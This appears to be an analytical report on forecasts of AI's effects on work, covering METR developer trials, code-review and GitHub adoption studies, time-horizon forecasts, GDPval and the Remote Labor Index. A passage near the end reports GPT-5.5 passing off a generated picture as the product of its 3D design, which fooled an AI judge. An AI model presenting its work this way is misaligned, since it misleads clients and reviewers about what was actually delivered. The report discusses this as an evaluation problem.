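The comparison works only if AI would threaten radiologists before other workers. Their work is digital and repetitive, which exposes them to automation, but the law protects them better than it does most office workers. A translator's customer can switch to AI today without asking a regulator, an insurer or another translator. The survival of radiologists is therefore weak evidence about jobs where the customer is free to choose AI and can tolerate a few mistakes.

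In content moderation, where a wrong decision rarely leads to a lawsuit, machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Works in Progress. Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, offers accountants as a counterexample. Insurers and payment rules gave them little of the protection that radiologists have, but they moved on to advisory work when spreadsheets took over their routine calculations in the 1990s. A job without legal protection can also survive if it includes a range of other tasks or if demand for the work grows.

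Other workers who use AI may also replace radiologists. Palazón says that emergency doctors in Spain already use it to read chest and bone X-rays when no radiologist is available, and that their diagnoses improve. A licensed doctor still makes the decision, so this kind of replacement avoids most of the legal obstacles. A forecaster who asks only whether software can replace radiologists would miss this possibility.

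## Software development

Programmers face few of the legal obstacles that slow the use of AI in radiology, and they have adopted it quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. If AI's effect on programming still arrives later than forecast, slow institutions can't be the main reason. Either AI can do less of the work than forecasters believed, or something within the work limits the gains.

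Software development also leaves records at each stage, so researchers can follow a gain from one stage to the next. A developer changes files in a project's repository (its shared store of code) and saves the changes as a commit. She then submits one or more commits as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the project. Other developers review the request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, merges it if it is good enough. Maintainers periodically publish a release for users to install.

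### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time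 spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The researchers estimated

change in time = (average time with AI available ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A simple comparison of the averages gave 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. The table compares the result with what people expected.

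| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 34 economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Trial result | +19% | 71 minutes |

All three groups overestimated the benefit of AI. The developers made the smallest error, but they still believed after the trial that AI had saved them time. They were wrong only about what AI would contribute, and were good at judging which tasks would take long, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

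Who the forecasters were does not explain much here. The machine-learning experts included staff of leading AI companies and the economists were mostly academics, yet the two groups' average forecasts differed by one percentage point. METR told both groups how the trial worked and which projects it covered, and paid them more for accurate answers. However, both groups were asked about the same single result, so their agreement may only mean that they relied on the same evidence.

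That evidence came mostly from simpler tasks. Earlier controlled experiments had found time savings of 21% to 56%, and the experts' forecasts are near the middle of that range. In the experiment with the largest saving, developers wrote a basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. Experts who applied such results to large, mature projects would have treated messy work as if it were well specified, which is the mistake the capability explanation describes.

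### Why the developers took longer

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the remaining ten. It warns that 16 developers are too few to establish any single cause.

Three of the five likely causes were limitations of the AI. It was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also said it did worse in large, complicated repositories. It lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why earlier contributors had solved a problem in a certain way. The fourth likely cause was that the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.

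The last of the five was over-optimism. Developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to, so any who knew it would slow them down could have worked without it. Some may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, but most seem not to have noticed that they were slower. A better model would have reduced the time lost to this misjudgement, but would not necessarily have corrected it.

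Becker and colleagues cautioned against applying the 19% to programming in general. Their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or on code that a developer has never seen. They also expected more reliable models, or better ways of using the existing ones, to speed up even these developers. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone could often write the central part of a change to some of the same projects, but they usually left out documentation or tests that the projects required.

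### A second trial and the developers who stayed away

METR began another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using AI agents. The results, published in February (METR 2026), cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Negative numbers mean that work went faster with AI, although some later accounts have read them the other way round. The estimated change in time was −18% for the ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new participants (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result is clear evidence that AI saved time.

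METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the data was missing the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

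Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, cutting her total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If she withholds from a trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, researchers will measure a fall from 12 hours to 11, or 8%. This bias grows as AI improves, because she will want to withhold more tasks. Forecasts of time savings would then look too high partly because the trial missed some of the savings.

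Other changes make the comparison with the first trial less reliable. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some developers off. People who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task took. The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones where METR had expected AI to help more. But their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers, though the difference could be due to chance or to which tasks they held back.

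The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved an estimated 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. If half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the ones with the largest gains, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, but 20% is still below the 24% that developers in the first trial had forecast for early 2025.

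METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a material speed-up from recent models, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone has to do the same tasks.

### What people say about their own productivity

METR also ran a survey, which avoids asking anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

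The speedup from AI can exceed the gain in value because people take on new tasks when those tasks become quick to do. A researcher might have AI build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken her a week by hand. She made the chart forty times as fast, but it was worth much less to her than a week's work if she would never have spent a week on it.

Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The original trial was under way in March 2025. Its participants thought they had saved 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8), close to the survey's figure, but they had actually slowed down. The survey respondents may still have been right about themselves, since they were different people doing different work.

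METR found other reasons for caution. Its own staff, who know about the gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and concluded that the two whose work it could inspect had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and the keenest users may have been the most likely to reply. Another survey in 2027 could show whether the forecast of 2.5 matches what people believe then, but not whether their output has risen that much.

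### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Measurements of time and developers' opinions don't show whether AI-written code is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark on which AI Digest's respondents had forecast too high a score, uses automated tests to check whether each repair works. A real project also has a maintainer, who has to keep working with the code after the repair is made.

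METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The code came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or reject code for reasons that vary from day to day.

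To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Suppose a model's repairs pass the automatic tests on 64% of tasks, and the maintainers would merge its code on 27%. The adjusted rate is 27 ÷ 0.68, or about 40%. This is 24 percentage points below the test score, which was also the average gap in the study. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the code that passed the tests.

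Some of the rejected code did not solve the problem or broke something else, but still passed the tests. These are failures of ability that the benchmark score does not reflect. Other code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of these rejections, and it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again.

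Forecasters also need to know whether the gap is growing. In METR's data, the share of code that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The evidence for this is weak, and among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is not statistically significant. A constant gap would mean a roughly fixed delay, as with messy tasks, while a widening gap would lengthen the delay each year.

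The reviewed repairs were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier review, in which METR's own staff judged AI's work on 18 tasks. A longer change gives a reviewer more to object to, so the share of acceptable code could be lower for larger pieces of work.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues studied the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met the target in ten months. A forecast of the same doubling within a year would have been correct.

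The share of the increase that came from AI is harder to estimate. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing as she used it more. Other statistical methods gave average effects between 14% and 42%, and the smallest of these could be due to chance.

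The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Still, the company had no limits on AI spending and was unusually keen on the technology, so the researchers regard their estimate as an upper bound for other companies. A company whose order had failed might also have been less willing to share its records.

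AI helped much more with new code than with old. In repositories created since 2022, it raised the number of pull requests by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. The company's target, budget and management were the same for both, so institutional delay can't easily explain the gap. The gap suggests that AI worked less well on old code, as in METR's first trial, although the newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools.

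The company then ran short of reviewers. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and by the end checked 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

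Reviewers elsewhere may also be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people left fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code showed traces of AI. The study covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

### From lines of code to downloads

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, from their first use of an AI tool. It compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to be using AI in the same period might have been using it privately. The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests the next piece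 of code as a developer types, while the agents in the last column write and edit code alongside the developer.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With all the tools together, including agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by 180% and releases by about 30%. A forecaster who expected releases to grow as fast as commits would have overestimated the growth in releases about sixfold.

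People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of about 23%, much less than the 109% for agents. The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits, because most developers had published no release beforehand, so the calculation left them out. For two of the three agents that developers worked with, the effect on releases was close to zero.

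To explain the shrinking gains, the three economists assume that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people work no faster at the next, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The numbers in this formula were chosen to fit the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives a 54% rise in files changed. The actual rise was 51%. With unlimited code (an infinite A), the formula would give a rise of only 59% in the output of the next stage, because people would still have to decide where the code belongs and fit it together.

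With agents, however, the number of files rose by 187%, far above that limit. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also do some of the work at later stages, such as preparing a whole pull request. Human work can therefore become less of a bottleneck once AI can do that work. A forecaster who treated the limit for autocomplete as permanent would have underestimated what agents could do.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser also multiplied. But newer monthly groups of apps did not attract more use in their first three months than earlier groups had, in any marketplace where the economists could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

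The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may have no time for more apps. If the new apps are worse, the cause could be something AI can't yet do, such as working out what users want. But if people already have all the apps they need, even excellent new ones would struggle to find an audience, and a better model would not change that. The data are consistent with both explanations and exclude software that companies write for their own use.

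Releases of Python packages, which programmers use as building blocks, show even less sign of an effect from AI. Packages from 2014 had six releases in their first year, according to *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026). That figure had reached ten by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, and was about 13 for packages that first appeared after ChatGPT's launch. Other tools, which automate testing and publishing, may explain much of the rise.

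### Better models or more practice

Both the company study and the GitHub study found that gains grew in the months after adoption, but they give different reasons. Gains that come from better models fit the capability explanation, while gains that take months of practice fit the target explanation.

Demirer and colleagues think better models are a more likely explanation than practice for the growth in developers' gains from AI. Among developers who adopted the agent Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release, its effect on commits was stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022 had the same model throughout, and their gains did not grow with practice. But autocomplete takes little skill to use, so they may have had less to learn.

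He and colleagues found that developers produced more as they gained experience with AI, but they could not separate this from the effect of new models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found a jump as large as those at the real release dates. Output was rising across the whole company at the time, so any date in that period would have looked important. Productive developers also gain experience faster, which could make practice look more valuable than it is.

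Review is also difficult to assign to one explanation. A shortage of reviewers is a bottleneck outside the model, but people review code because it might be wrong. If AI made so few mistakes that a company could safely skip review, the bottleneck would disappear even with the same number of reviewers. The shortage therefore supports the target explanation only for code that is already good enough to merge. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing AI code from 2024 and 2025, so much of the reviewers' work at that time was still necessary because of what AI could not do.

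### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He did not specify whose code, or whether to count lines, functions or whole changes.

The forecast was too early even for his own company. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, eight months after the later deadline. Before February 2025 the share had been in the low single digits. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labelled as written by AI. Both figures come from the companies' own records, and a pull request labelled this way may contain some code that a person wrote.

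The available counts for programming as a whole are much lower. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub. The study appeared in January 2026, so its data describe an earlier period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in 17% of merged pull requests by the end of its data. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone signed more than 5% of public commits by early 2026. The last two figures are minimums, because many developers submit AI's code under their own names. No count shows that AI wrote 90% of all code by September 2025, and the evidence from two companies that adopted AI unusually fast makes it very unlikely.

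Amodei's error was still smaller than the one a cautious forecaster could have made about the same companies. A forecaster who extended the slow growth of earlier years in a straight line would have expected AI to write perhaps 10% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, when the actual share was at least 80%. If the share was 3% in early 2025, the odds that AI had written a given piece of merged code rose more than a hundredfold, from about 1 to 32 to at least 4 to 1.

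The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. Suppose a developer's output rises by 741%, the average increase in lines of code with agents, from 100 lines a week to 841. If she still types 100 lines herself, AI writes 88% of her code without replacing any of her own. In the period that Daniotti and colleagues studied, however, most AI-written functions probably replaced ones that people would otherwise have written. If AI's 29% had all been added to what people wrote before, the total would have risen by about 41% (1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41), but Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI raised developers' contributions by only 3.6%.

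## Tests built from messy and long work

Counts of code and releases reflect both what AI can do and how companies use it. Several recent tests avoid this by taking tasks from real jobs and scoring only the result. These tests belong in the mixed cell, where messy work is measured by a test score. Forecasts that put progress too late here would favour the target explanation, while forecasts that put it too early would favour the capability explanation. Either conclusion needs a dated forecast, because forecasters may have expected even a score that doubled in a year.

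| Test | What the system has to do | Who judges the result | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 361 short computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | A program | 24.5% (late 2024) | 72.6% (end of 2025) |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, averaging 7 hours for a person | Experts, who compare it with a professional's work | 47.6% (launch, 2025) | Over 85% (2026) |
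| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, averaging 29 hours | People, who compare it with the freelancer's work | 2.5% (launch, 2025) | 16.1% (mid-2026) |

OSWorld is the least messy of the three. Epoch AI describes its tasks as simple and realistic, and each has a definite end. The 2025 survey's forecast for OSWorld was too low, at 60% against an actual score of 72.6%, but both explanations imply that forecasts for short, well-specified tasks will be too low. OSWorld 2.0 followed in 2026, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of its scores.

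### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's time horizon is measured in hours, so it has no maximum score. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, though it often has to estimate the times for the longest tasks. It then has each AI system attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the fitted success rate is 50% and 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

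METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who had known this in 2024 might have expected horizons to grow more slowly once they passed 30 minutes. They grew faster, so the dates she predicted would have been too late.

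### Forecasts of the time horizon

The expert panel's spring forecast, a rise in the record 80% horizon from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, amounts to

log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months,

or one doubling every 7.1 months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time of METR's 50% horizon at about 210 days, which is almost the same, but the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of 2026.

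The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2030 as the date for eight-hour tasks, which implies an even slower pace. Task length would have to double only once every 29 months to go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the start of 2030. Some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, and others may not have checked their two answers against each other.

METR measured one model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, 18 minutes short of the panel's forecast for December. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model at 4 hours, which would already be above the forecast. The difference may arise because METR sometimes re-estimates older results when it changes its method. The record will probably reach the panel's forecast before December, because it can't fall and METR's November update reportedly found that some abilities were still improving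 exponentially.

People who follow AI more closely expected faster growth. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on the doubling time that would best fit METR's frontier results at the end of 2026. In early March, the median forecast in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was about 3.9 months, with only a 5% chance of more than seven. The comparison is rough because the market concerns a fitted trend, while the panel forecast a record. Still, the traders expected growth almost twice as fast on the same test, so the choice of forecaster mattered a good deal here.

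In early 2026, even forecasters who firmly expected fast AI progress had underestimated its speed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. A horizon that doubles every 5.5 months grows 4.5-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

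In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that the record 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR may not be able to tell which forecast was better. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Only 19 of METR's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

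A year earlier, bold expectations had been too early. Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, although he did not present this as his median forecast. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. A commenter on tdo's post read one line of the graph in *AI 2027* as a forecast of an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, although the error in that graph probably explains part of the miss.

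Thus, in 2025 forecasters expected results on this test sooner than they came, while in early 2026 similar forecasters expected them later than they came. The target and the kind of work were the same, so something else must have reversed the error. The most likely cause is that progress sped up. Forecasters who extrapolated the latest trend would then have predicted results too late, whatever the test measured.

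### When METR added tasks that need judgment

Most of METR's original tasks were long but not very messy, because a program could check the result. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for abilities that matter in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and said these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

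These results fit half of the capability explanation, since AI was weaker where nobody could check success automatically. They don't show whether forecasters expected too much, which is the other half. No forecast of either task seems to exist, and Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results didn't surprise him. Scores alone, whether low or rising fast, don't show whether forecasts were too early or too late.

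The new tasks could also affect how accurate earlier forecasts appear. The Manifold market will use an updated set of tasks if it is a clear successor, with tasks of similar difficulty at each length. But programming and test-design tasks that each take a person ten hours may differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If the organisers count the open-ended tasks, horizons could look shorter, and forecasts that would have been too late could seem accurate or too early.

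### Hours on the test and hours at work

A long time horizon on METR's tests does not guarantee an equally long one in the workplace. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' tasks, Naam calculates that AI had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

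Part of the gap arises because the two measures are based on different people's time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, while a specialist might do the same task in as little as a tenth of the time. A specialist's half-hour task could therefore count as five hours in METR's test. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which could come from messier work. It would be unfair to count the whole 33-fold difference as forecasters' error, because many forecasters were predicting METR's measure and some had warned that real work would take AI longer.

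Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its present size. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ho's rough formula, in which the odds of success equal the time horizon divided by the length of the task, turns these rates into horizons. For a task of three hours,

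March: (0.23 ÷ 0.77) × 3 = 0.9 hours
October: (0.46 ÷ 0.54) × 3 = 2.6 hours.

For a six-hour task, the horizon rises from 0.9 to 3.2 hours. Either way, it doubled about every four or five months, close to the recent pace in METR's tests. On these figures, real research tasks are harder for AI by a roughly constant factor, so AI would reach a given horizon on them later but improve at about the same rate.

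Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Both results can be true if agents improved on long tasks but continued to fail at some short ones. For a 50% horizon of about three hours, Ho's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes, well above Naam's 16 minutes. Success also clearly depends on the kind of task, since OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models. Researchers may also have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved, so nobody can yet tell how much of either trend reflects better AI.

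### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to cover much more of the economy than software. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to American output, picked 44 occupations done largely on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation that meets international health standards. The AI system gets the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the standards on the web and returns a finished file. Experts compare it with a professional's version, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

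The usual score adds AI's wins and ties, so AI can score above 50% without being better than the professionals. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. With the same share of ties, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would have won 43% of the comparisons and scored 57%. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work more than twice as often as the professional's, 60% to 26%.

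By early 2026, AI had overtaken professionals on much of GDPval, but this doesn't show that it had done so in messy office work, because GDPval's tasks include everything the system needs. An account manager pricing equipment for a client would usually have to find the right price list among several, know which discounts the firm gives to old customers and perhaps ask what the equipment is for. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time, because they ask for an analysis of a period that is now over. One asks for an outlook on the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a system with web access can look up what happened.

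APEX-Agents, another test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, restores some of the clutter of office work. It gives the system tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, among folders of duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. The top score in February was only 30%, even though the tasks take experts about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, so length clearly wasn't what made APEX-Agents harder. The clutter can't account for the whole difference, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models, and the two tests use different marking schemes.

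Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of GDPval's scores, although a forecasting site may have hosted a question about them. The rapid rise in scores therefore isn't evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast they would rise.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from finished freelance commissions instead of invented tasks. It tests whether AI's gains in knowledge and reasoning translate into economic value (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025). Its 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and web applications. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good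 as the freelancer's.

When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best system passed on 2.5% of its projects, or six of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, though The Decoder gives the figure as 16.1%. The odds of success rose about sevenfold on the index in under eight months and about sixfold on GDPval in roughly a year. The index's gain is smaller in percentage points because multiplying the odds adds fewer points when a score starts near zero.

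Some of that gain came from a better set-up. The first systems had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By the time Fable 5 was tested, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. The limited time and software therefore partly explain the low launch score, and a forecaster who took that score as a measure of ability would have started the forecast from too low a level.

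The one numerical forecast that seems to have survived is another Manifold market, which copied its question from AI Digest's survey for 2026. No median from the survey itself appears to be public. On 7 February, when the record was about 4%, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave these chances for the best score by the end of the year:

| Best score | Chance |
|---|---|
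| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10% to 20% | 20% |
| 20% to 30% | 24% |
| 30% to 40% | 18% |
| 40% to 50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The median forecast is about 30%. If the record stays at 16.1%, the outcome percentile will be about 18, which would make the forecast early. Newer models could still raise the record before the deadline. The improved set-up doesn't explain the error, because it pushed the score up towards the forecast.

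The capability explanation predicts this kind of result, in which forecasters overestimate a test score. However, the evidence comes from a single market with about 20 traders, and the question's design may have contributed. The possible answers were equal bands that ran up to 80% or more, and traders may have spread their bets too widely. They gave more than a one-in-five chance that the score would rise from 4% to at least 50% in less than a year. In a play-money market, few people have much reason to correct the odds on an unlikely band.

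Brand and Burnham made a more cautious forecast the same month but gave no date. They thought it reasonable to expect that AI would take longer to master the Remote Labor Index than GDPval or APEX-Agents. So far, the forecast has held for GDPval.

### What remains of the mess

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, but it gives the AI system information that the freelancer may have had to discover during the work. Freelancers assembled the test's projects after finishing them, and reviewers checked that the instructions were complete. Suppose a homeowner sends a designer a few photographs and asks for a redesigned bathroom. The designer asks how wide the doorway is, and the homeowner remembers that the pipes can't move and, after seeing a draft, decides that he wants a bath. A brief written after the job can include all three details, so an AI system would have them from the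 start.

Quality is still hard to judge when messy work is packaged as a test. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and compared them. The agent was calibrated on older models, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating that kind of software. METR likewise found in its merge reviews that code can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable to a maintainer.

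A long project is not necessarily messy. In her March post, Cotra points out that people can divide most very long projects into shorter pieces. An accountant who spends ten minutes on each of 300 invoices works for 50 hours, but an AI system that can check one invoice can probably check them all. On the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. It took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, yet it could not transcribe music or try out a video game, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects time horizons as a summary of its results.

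Missing context can't be the main reason for low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the brief supplies it. AI's weakness with images, sound and specialised software is a better explanation. The early Manifold forecast, if it holds up, would then support the general idea that AI gains some abilities more slowly than forecasters expect, but not the narrower claim that unstated context and other people hold it back.

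The late forecasts of METR's horizon and OSWorld also give little support to the target explanation. Both tests consist mainly of tasks with checkable results, so late forecasts would also follow from the capability explanation. A test nearer the middle of the mixed cell would use each freelance project twice. One version would give the AI system the complete brief. The other would give it only the client's first message, with a person available to answer questions and change the request. Forecasters would predict both scores. If they overestimated only the score on the incomplete brief, the missing context would explain the error, since the project, the judges and the forecasters would be the same.

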